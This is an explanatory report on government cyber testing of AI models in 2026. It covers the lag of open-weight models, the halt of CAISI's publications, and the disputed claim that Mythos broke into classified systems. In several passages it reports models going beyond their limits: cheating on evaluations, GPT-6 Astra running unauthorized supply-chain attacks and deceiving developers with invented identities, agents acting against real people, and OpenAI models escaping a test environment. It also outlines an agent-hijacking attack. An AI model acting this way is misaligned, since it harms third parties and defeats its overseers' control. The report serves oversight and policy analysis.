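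UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may slightly overestimate their lag. Its finding that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 is the best-supported result here, because CAISI found the same using different tasks.

There was less agreement about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026. The American government estimated that it was about four months behind on cyber, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's cyber index puts it six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), argued that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after Anthropic announced it. In Anthropic's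 tests, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic had reasons to stress the threat, because it competes with Z.ai and had defended its limited release of Mythos Preview as a head start for defenders.

A difference of two or three months matters a great deal here because Mythos Preview brought a jump in capability in April. If Epoch AI counts back from GLM-5.3's launch, the model is level with the closed models of January or February, before that jump. By Anthropic's ExploitBench figures, GLM-5.3 comes after it.

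On some tasks there may be no lag. The security company A Security had seven models look for planted flaws in mock web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test included no Anthropic model, and every model worked inside the company's own attack system, which gave them leads to follow.

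### Budgets and safeguards

Testers try to give every model the same token budget, but a small budget can narrow the measured gap between open-weight and closed models. UK AISI found that recent models gain the most from higher token limits, so a low limit holds back the strongest models most. To check whether this affected its comparison, UK AISI raised the limit on single tasks to 50 million tokens and used its full set of tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before.

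The same number of tokens costs different amounts on different models. A full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could buy about seventy DeepSeek attempts for the price of one Opus attempt. The extra attempts would help only if DeepSeek sometimes got much further than its average, but a lag measured at equal cost might well be shorter than one measured at equal tokens.

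The lag does not measure what members of the public can get from each model, because CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, though not their trained refusals. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as its users would on ten ExploitBench tasks, and the model never refused. It refused most of a separate set of openly malicious requests, but its users can remove such refusals because they have the parameters. If a classifier keeps blocking someone's exploit work on an American model, that person may get more help from an open-weight model that is months behind it.

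### The cyber time horizon

UK AISI also measures progress without comparing countries. It estimates how long each of its single tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It calls this length the model's cyber time horizon. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning an estimated 80% success rate on tasks that would take a human expert 16 minutes. The model itself may be much faster or slower.

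In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and UK AISI said it could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

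The February estimate does not depend on any single model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. The task lengths are less reliable, because UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. The longest task takes twelve hours, so the task set can barely measure models that have saturated it.

Other groups have found similar rates. UK AISI calculates that results from METR, a non-profit that applies the same idea to software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

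How much a lag matters depends on the doubling time. If horizons double every 8 months, a model that is 7 months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader can. If they double every 4.7 months, it can handle tasks about a third as long. The open-weight lag could therefore shrink in months while the capability gap stays the same or grows.

### What "months behind" can tell a government

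A lag is most useful as an estimate of preparation time. UK AISI uses it to estimate that defenders with access to the best closed models have perhaps 4 to 7 months before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. An official who wants to restrict a closed model can use the same figure to estimate roughly how soon foreigners will be able to download something comparable. Another closed model may match the restricted one sooner. On some tests, GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks.

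Such planning assumes that the next lag will resemble the last one. UK AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump of April 2026. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind in general ability. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap for Chinese models might grow to nine months, citing tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips and better defences against distillation (training a model on a rival's answers).

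Closed models have also improved since the July estimate, which compared open-weight models with closed models that are no longer the most capable. In December UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a new cyber range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, with their cyber safeguards off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve the range, which had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

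A lag also doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the American leaders, but it finished The Last Ones once. If the concern is attacks on small, badly defended companies, a model far behind the leaders can still be capable enough to carry them out.

A lag in months is an average over many tasks, but a reported jailbreak may have unlocked only one. A model that is six months behind overall may do that task just as well or fail at it completely, so officials responding to the jailbreak need someone to test the weaker model on the same task.

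## What agencies publish about their tests, and what they withhold

On 23 July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It was one of the few government test reports that the American public saw that summer. The report was short, open about its method and careful in most of its claims, but readers had to read far into it to learn what the headline findings meant.

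### The Kimi K3 report from top to bottom

NIST opened with three findings. Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading models at writing exploits and attacking a simulated company network, it was better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Most of the information needed to interpret these findings comes later:

| What readers learn | Where they learn it |
|---|---|
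| The results are preliminary | Title and first finding |
| The American models had their system-level safeguards off | Below the first chart |
| Moonshot's hosting limited which tests the agencies ran | Below the first chart |
| Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark | Above the second chart |
| Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts | Near the end |
| The network had no defenders and a deliberately built way in | Near the end, in the same paragraph |

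The agencies display the word "preliminary" prominently but give the reasons for it less prominence. They ran a small set of tests and published a week after Kimi K3's release, four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised to let people download the model. The AI Security Institute had already said that it would run its usual tests on the model after that.

NIST did not say whether it used "significantly" to mean "by a lot" or, in the statistical sense, "by more than chance would explain". Both are true of the gap in exploit-writing. NIST's charts of exploit-writing scores have error bars showing 95% confidence intervals, but the text gives no figures for them. For the simulated network, NIST gave only average step counts, with no margin of error.

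The American models were tested with their safeguards disabled, so the tests could not show whether those safeguards would have held. There is therefore no American result to compare with the finding about safeguards. This limitation does not appear in the headline findings.

The headline findings omit the most alarming result, Kimi K3's one complete network attack. But the assessment does describe the attack elsewhere, and it puts the qualifications directly after the claim.

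NIST's text names no American model and refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Two weeks earlier, CAISI had named Mythos Preview and given its score in the report on GLM-5.2. NIST did not explain the change. It also dated an update to 12 August without saying what it had altered, so someone who cited the July version cannot tell whether the update affects their citation. By contrast, OpenAI explains in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) which sections it revised on 9 September and why. A system card is a developer's own account of a model's tests and risks.

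News outlets ran contrasting headlines about the same assessment, including The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Both headlines are accurate. The Decoder reported that safeguards were disabled and that the network had no defenders, but not that the results were preliminary or that the network had a built-in way through. It also reported that only a small group of models could complete the range, whereas NIST had written that this was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models".

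### Findings that come through the developer

The public often learns of a government finding from the company whose model the government tested. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. That month, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reported UK AISI's findings about the model from OpenAI's release material. UK AISI did not publish its own post until 28 September, so for more than three weeks the public account of its test came from OpenAI.

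Companies' accounts of government tests can be informative. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI disclosed the success rate, an outline of the method and CAISI's initial mistake, but it also chose which tests to write about and presented them as examples of successful cooperation.

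Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong" is much less informative, because CAISI does not appear to have published this judgement. Outsiders cannot tell what the researchers measured, how long they spent attacking the safeguards, which version they tested, or whether they expressed any reservations. They also cannot tell whether the quotation summarises a formal test or comes from a conversation. It is more believable because Anthropic also disclosed an unfavourable result, UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak.

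CAISI also could not easily confirm or correct the quotation, because White House officials had reportedly told it in early June to stop publishing its assessments.

### The order to stop publishing

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give CAISI new models to test before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

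The Wall Street Journal reported the wider halt on 9 June, in a story by Amrith Ramkumar that Hindustan Times also ran, under the title *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to people familiar with the matter, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the executive order of 2 June. CAISI could continue testing and advising other agencies. The same people said White House officials had also ordered the removal of the May announcement.

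The sources gave no official reason beyond the timing. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and some resented the executive order for giving a new group work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but she neither confirmed nor denied the report, so the account comes only from unnamed people, some of whom may have had a stake in the dispute. The halt cannot have been a response to the directive against Fable 5, because the Journal reported the halt three days before the directive.

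Senator Budd, a Republican, relied on press reports for his letter of 26 June. He argued that published results help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

Two more letters followed in August. In one, dated 3 August, five senators asked six senior officials, including Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, for the public standards the government uses to decide that a model is too dangerous (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked which agencies judge the risk, whether independent experts can take part in benchmarking, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

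Ten days later, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why the administration had blocked CAISI's reports. In his letter, Khanna quoted the finding about Kimi K3's safeguards and kept the word "preliminary", but omitted the context that the agencies had tested the American models with their safeguards switched off.

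The campaign group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy of the government's testing framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

### Did the halt cover only American models?

The reported instruction covered model assessments in general, but CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report and the joint Kimi K3 report the following month. An exemption for Chinese models would explain this. The administration had political reasons to want such reports, since they showed American models ahead of Chinese ones.

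But an exemption would also mean that the halt changed little, because CAISI had rarely published reports devoted to American models. UK AISI's list of publications includes two joint tests with the American centre, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 that December, both before the centre was renamed CAISI. CAISI's best-known assessments, beginning with DeepSeek in September 2025, were of Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison.

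Officials may instead have approved the July reports one by one, or the halt may have lapsed for a time. No official has said publicly which happened.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models also became narrower. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to study these models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cited press reports that the latest evaluations no longer included such findings. By 8 November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing research, without mentioning an exception for China.

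The public got cyber results for two Chinese models in July and apparently no new model assessment from CAISI after that, apart from the unexplained update in August. In October, however, the company Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISI, along with results for about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

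### The reporting line to the White House

Two anonymous sources told the Associated Press that CAISI officials report informally to a White House office. If so, political staff might be able to change a finding before publication, though the sources gave no example of this. The sources knew of conversations that were still going on, so the arrangement may not have been final. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

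An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one because it may leave no record of who asked for a change. But if the Journal's account is right, White House officials were already able to stop a CAISI report in June without such an arrangement. A reporting line would give them more opportunity to influence a report while CAISI was still writing it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion.

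### Britain kept publishing

UK AISI continued to name American models and publish their scores. In its spring 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In July UK AISI reported that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations by doing something forbidden or out of scope to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Any cheating that UK AISI fails to detect can inflate the scores it publishes.

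UK AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra was awkward for OpenAI. The institute had tested Astra before release in a simulation, with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra carried out supply-chain attacks on software outside the scope of its task, slipping harmful code into programs that other people install. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

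UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. UK AISI said the test's main weakness was that Astra may have noticed the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. The rates therefore do not show how often Astra would attack real software, especially with its classifiers on.

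UK AISI has also disclosed its own failures. In August it reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. It said the test consisted of 122 runs with seven models, and it released a technical report. It later published posts about its security changes and about why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

UK AISI was just as open about mistakes in the December test of Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A fault in the range's router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they started further in than it had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limitations: no security staff watched the network, the testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and the software lacked recent updates.

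These qualifications do not always reach readers. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gave the time of the fastest of twelve successful runs in its headline, though the article also gave the median of about 15 hours. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* described the setup error clearly but called the simulated company "weakly defended", a phrase UK AISI had used for its older range.

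UK AISI does not publish everything either. It tested open-weight models during 2025 but kept the results internal until July 2026. In December it wrote that the Astra models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". It attributed this to new behaviour it had seen in the tests, so the remark is probably about the limits of testing rather than withheld results.

### What should stay secret

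Agencies have good reasons to withhold some of this material. The Astra models got through Zero Energy by developing new techniques, and a full account could help attackers use them on a real network. Publishing a jailbreak that still works could also help attackers. Developers also show testers unreleased models and how their safeguards work, which competitors would like to see. The five senators accepted both concerns in part by allowing for a classified annex and asking how the government would protect companies' confidential information.

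Tests lose value once developers know them, because models can learn the answers in training. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need tests containing material models have never seen. Scale makes money from building such tests, but the problem is well known. It is a reason to withhold the questions but not the scores. CAISI kept some of its tests private when it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and still published the results.

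A similar division would work for most of the other material. An agency can publish a model's success rate, the number of attempts and the test conditions without including an exploit or describing how a classifier works. It would have to be more careful with a threshold that triggers government review, because a developer who knew the exact figure might tune a model to score just below it.

Publishing test results lets outsiders find mistakes. Anyone can see that Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark, or that GLM-5.2 scored differently in two government reports two weeks apart. Publishing results also helps defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the Zero Energy result to urge organisations to fix flaws within hours and take old, unmonitored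 systems offline. The NCSC warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

Another problem arises when a government publishes on some countries' models and not others. If the American government reports mainly on Chinese models, the American public learns about their weaknesses from the government, but has only developers and the British government as sources on the weaknesses of American models.

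Some results will have to stay classified, which limits who can check them. The NSA's director both helps to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch an error. She proposes having research centres that the government already funds for defence work, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the results. These centres have secure facilities, and because their outside work is restricted, they do not depend on AI developers for money. The extra review would take time, the agencies would still make the final decision, and the public might never see the result.

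## How a classified test result became a public claim

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a public hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and "not in weeks but in hours". He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Within ten days, social media users were sharing the remark as official confirmation that an AI had hacked the NSA. An unnamed official then gave a milder account, saying the model had found flaws during a test. The NSA declined to comment, so outsiders had only these second-hand accounts of what had happened.

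### What Warner told the hearing

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, is vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose members receive classified briefings, but he made this remark at an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. The Banking Committee's notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, one from a trade association and three from policy institutes. None represented the NSA, so none could confirm or qualify Warner's claim. The notice includes no transcript, but PBS streamed the hearing on the same page as Huamani's *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (2026).

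Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* quotes the remark at greater length than the news reports did. In this version, Warner says "thank God it was Anthropic", repeats what Rudd had reported, and warns against relying on voluntary testing when a company has a less ethical chief executive. He was using the NSA result to argue for mandatory tests of AI models. A dramatic account of the result helped that argument, and he had little reason to list the test conditions in a passing remark.

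Warner did not witness the test, and Rudd probably didn't either, since a general who runs two large organisations would normally hear about a technical exercise from his staff. The testers' findings had therefore probably passed through at least two people before they reached the public, and each could have shortened or simplified them. The blog quotes Warner as saying that Rudd "came and said" Mythos had broken in, but Warner doesn't say when Rudd said this or who else was present.

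### How the claim spread

The Economist quoted Warner on 14 June, in an article about the export-control directive the government had issued the day after the hearing. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* reproduces the passage, which compares AI with encryption and then repeats Warner's claim without specifying what kind of test the NSA had run.

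The claim began to spread widely a week later, over the weekend of 20 and 21 June. According to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, social media users removed the context and rephrased the claim as "NSA confirms a breach". The NSA had confirmed nothing, and Warner had not described an outside attack.

News sites also changed the claim. Mishra's *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours* (2026) dropped "almost" from the headline but kept it in the text. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* also described the systems as the NSA's. Warner had said "our" systems, which could mean the NSA's, the military's or the whole government's.

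Other changes made the claim sound more official. Security Affairs moved the remark to an Intelligence Committee hearing, where readers would expect a senator to discuss evidence he had examined. NDTV Profit's *Mythos Jitters* turned the hearing into a briefing where Rudd himself made the claim. Even Virtual Uncle, which set out to correct the viral version, seems to have misattributed The Economist's comparison with encryption to Warner.

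Some writers added reassuring details. International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* described "authorised testing" and a "red team drill", in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Straight Arrow News then repeated this, citing International Business Times, so the two reports amounted to only one source. The description was plausible, and an official soon confirmed that there had been a test. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) pointed out that most of the technical detail behind the claim was not public.

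Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, who wrote its article, responded on X on 21 June. He wrote that it would be "a mistake to read that literally, I think", because the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". He had quoted Warner to show how powerful the model was, and said he should have added caveats.

Joshi had quoted Warner accurately, and his correction was about how readers should interpret the quotation. His explanation of the result was a guess, as his "I think" suggests, and he did not claim to know how the NSA had run the exercise. Still, he had good reason to be cautious, since a claim about nearly every classified system needs more support than one sentence at a hearing.

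The correction probably reached fewer people than the claim. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, told Straight Arrow News that corrections often do not go viral and may never reach the people who believed the original claim.

### What the official told the Associated Press

On 23 June, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press the first account from inside the government. The Seattle television station KIRO 7 published the agency's full report, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for selected defenders. The model had identified "certain vulnerabilities" within hours, the official said, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

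| Account | What the model did | Which systems | What took hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, 11 June | "Broke into" them | "Almost all of our classified systems" | Breaking in |
| Viral posts, 20–21 June | Breached them, with supposed confirmation from the NSA | The NSA's | Breaking in |
| Joshi, 21 June | Less than a literal reading suggests, probably with other tools | Not specified | Not specified |
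| Unnamed official, 23 June | Identified "certain vulnerabilities" | "Highly sensitive and secure" government systems | Finding the flaws |

The official confirmed that a test on sensitive systems had produced results quickly, but did not repeat "almost all" and spoke of finding flaws rather than breaking in. The statement does not contradict Warner. Mythos or human testers may have exploited the flaws a few days later, or the testers may have stopped once they had a list of flaws to fix.

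Only some outlets preserved this ambiguity. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) kept the words "within that time". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) kept their substance but called the test a red-team exercise, a term the Associated Press had not used. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) said that finding the vulnerabilities did not mean anyone had exploited them, which turned a caveat about speed into one about whether the model had exploited anything.

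The Associated Press made two connections that the official may not have made. Its headline called the systems "classified", but the article's text described them as "highly sensitive and secure". The article also treated Warner's remark as referring to the same test. This is very likely right, because both accounts involve Mythos, secret systems and a timescale of hours, but the article does not attribute the connection to the official.

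### From finding a flaw to breaking in

The two accounts differ greatly. Suppose a model scans an agency's network and reports that a print server has a known flaw. An intruder would first have to reach the server, then write an exploit that works on that exact version. If the server held nothing secret, the intruder would also need a route to a more valuable machine. Governments normally keep classified networks separate from the public internet, which makes even reaching the server difficult for an outsider.

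On ExploitBench, a public test, Mythos Preview ran its own code through only about half of the flaws it had triggered. A model that found flaws in nearly every system might therefore have been able to take over far fewer.

A system usually has many possible flaws, though, and an attacker needs only one that works. Mythos Preview also completed some full attacks on UK AISI's simulated company network, so Warner's version was not impossible. Security professionals sometimes say they "broke into" a system when they have only shown that it could be done. If Rudd or his staff used the phrase this way, all the accounts could be describing the same result.

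### What outsiders would need to know

The significance of the result depends on whether the testers used working systems or copies built for testing. Virtual Uncle calls replicas the "credible reading" but offers no evidence. Straight Arrow News, again following International Business Times, describes a search of the NSA's actual networks. A copy might be easier to attack because it might lack the staff and alarms that protect the original. On a working system, the testers would have had good reason to look for flaws without exploiting them, because a failed exploit can crash a machine.

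What the exercise shows also depends on whether Mythos could read the source code. Source code helped the model find its best-known flaws, such as the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, which is open source. If the NSA gave it the code for internal software, the model had something a foreign attacker would first have to steal. The exercise would then be a good guide to what defenders can find, but would overstate the threat from outside attackers.

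The model's starting position could matter as much. A model with an ordinary employee's account starts roughly where a spy inside the agency would. A model that starts outside the network has to get past its separation from the internet, and success from there would be among the most alarming results. A model with an administrator's account could already control many of the machines it was supposed to break into.

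Neither Warner nor the official said how much help the model had. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, called Mythos Preview "extremely autonomous" in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). That description would fit an exercise with little human involvement. Joshi guessed that the model had been used alongside other tools. Expert testers might also have pointed it at promising targets and discarded its false alarms. In that case, the testers' skill accounted for some of the speed, and a criminal with the same model would not match it.

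Warner and the official both said "Mythos" without giving a version. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two days before the hearing, while its partners had been using Mythos Preview since April. Unless Anthropic gave the NSA early access to Mythos 5, the agency probably tested Mythos Preview, which was not one of the two models named in the directive. The test did not measure how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, because it used a model meant for vetted partners.

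The number of systems may be the most important missing figure. "Almost all" could mean nine out of ten or 900 out of 1,000. It could also refer only to the systems in the exercise. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that Mythos had penetrated nearly every system "it was tested against", a much narrower claim than Warner's. The testers may also have chosen old systems they already suspected were weak, in which case the result would not show that the rest of the government's networks were equally exposed.

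"Not in weeks but in hours" implies a comparison, presumably with a human team. To be useful, the comparison would need to use the same systems, access and definition of success for the model and the team, and count the time people spent preparing the model and checking its answers. Without those details, readers can tell that somebody found the model surprisingly fast, but not how much faster it was.

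### Why the claim was hard to correct

People who know a classified result usually cannot publish it, so the public hears only what someone chooses to mention. Warner mentioned the part that supported mandatory testing. The official who spoke to the Associated Press added a qualification, but the report does not say why. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, other officials told Bloomberg that the NSA had tried the model on Microsoft's software, but they did not say what flaws it had found. Outsiders cannot tell whether these accounts describe one exercise or several.

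The NSA could not easily correct the record without revealing sensitive information. If it had said that Mythos broke into only two systems out of fifty, foreign spies would have learned that two of them had serious weaknesses. Even a simple denial can be risky, because people may take the agency's silence about the next claim as confirmation. Refusing to comment on any claim avoids this problem but leaves exaggerated claims unanswered.

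Anthropic declined to comment on the Associated Press report. A company that helps intelligence agencies test secret systems would soon lose that work if it discussed the results. Anthropic's interests were also mixed, because the claim was good publicity for Mythos as a security tool but appeared while the company was trying to persuade the government to lift the directive.

The NSA may have been unable to repeat the exercise. Reuters cited a New York Times report, also from 23 June, that the agency had lost access to Mythos during the government's dispute with Anthropic.

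The government said more about a different problem in November 2026, when the NSA's internal network for classified information went offline. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, explained the failure on television the same day. He said staff had been installing urgent fixes for flaws that AI had helped find in the programming language PHP, and some systems had not restarted properly. The NSA mentioned only a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance.

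Clayton had much less sensitive information to protect than the NSA did in June. The FBI, the NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA had publicly warned about the PHP flaws weeks earlier, and the agency had already told staff to stagger their arrival times, so his explanation gave attackers little new information. A list of flaws that Mythos had found in classified systems would have been much more useful to them, at least until the government fixed them all.

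The outage also suggests why testers might stop after finding flaws in a working system. If a planned repair can take down a classified network, an experimental attack on one could do the same.

### A public warning from the Five Eyes

On 22 June, the day before the Associated Press report, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand publicly warned governments and companies to "act now" to improve their defences. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, a CNN report by Regan, quotes the alliance as predicting that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. The alliance added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

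The agencies recommended replacing old systems, fixing faulty software and limiting access to critical systems. They also suggested using AI to find flaws sooner and respond faster to attacks. The passages CNN quotes contain no test results and mention no specific model. Readers can act on the advice without those details, since it would be sensible even if the agencies were wrong about the timing.

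Five governments endorsed the statement's wording, so readers did not have to guess who had said it or whether a senator had remembered it correctly, as they might with a leak. But outsiders could not check the forecast against evidence. "Months" is also vague, since it could mean two months or eighteen, and the quoted passages do not specify what event would show that the forecast had come true.

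The warning is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Warner's remark. According to CNN's summary, models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were still months away. If Mythos had already broken into almost every American classified system unaided, such a model existed by June. This is weak evidence for the milder account, because the agencies may have meant models in the hands of criminals and hostile states, or may have avoided wording that hinted at the NSA's result.

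### How much weight to give people who were briefed

Warner had information that his critics lacked, and he evidently thought the danger was serious. Senators on the Intelligence Committee can question agency heads in private and ask about test conditions that outsiders cannot check. But they depend on those agencies for information and rarely have the technical staff to examine a test themselves. The NSA also had a stake in the subject, because the executive order of 2 June had just given it a leading role in assessing frontier models.

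Warner kept pressing for mandatory testing but did not repeat the NSA claim in two later public statements. On 21 July he announced a bill that would require secure testing of the most advanced models. In his prepared speech, he warned that such models could "help identify cyber vulnerabilities" and automate sophisticated operations (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). That is closer to what the official told the Associated Press than to what Warner had said in June.

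Warner was also one of the five senators who wrote to the administration in August about its standards for restricting models. Their "dramatic example" of the risk was a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Warner may have dropped the NSA claim because he had come to doubt it, because someone had asked him to, or because the July incident was public and was a better example.

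Even without the NSA exercise, UK AISI's published results on Mythos Preview support his broader concern, and they include the number of attempts and the test conditions. They are weaker evidence about classified systems than a well-documented NSA result would be, but much better evidence than a remark about an exercise whose conditions nobody outside the government knows.

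## The export-control powers that can reach an AI model

The Commerce Department does not have to publish its evidence before it restricts an export, so a classified test like the one Senator Warner described could be reason enough to act. But the department needs legal authority over whatever it restricts. Congress wrote American export law mainly for goods, software and know-how that pass from one person to another, whereas someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet gets the model's answers but not a copy of the model.

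### When an export needs a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commodities, software and technology. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as a blueprint. Published information is generally exempt, so emailing a textbook abroad doesn't require a licence. The same exemption generally covers the parameters of open-weight models.

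An exporter first looks for the item on a control list. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the entry and the destination. Advanced AI chips, for example, are on the list and need a licence for China. Most consumer goods are not listed and can go to most countries without a licence.

The exporter then has to consider who will use the item and for what. Under end-use controls, even an unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows it is for certain purposes, such as building missiles or helping Chinese military intelligence.

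A company that needs a licence applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application. The government has 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the President. If BIS plans to refuse, it gives the applicant its reasons and 20 days to reply.

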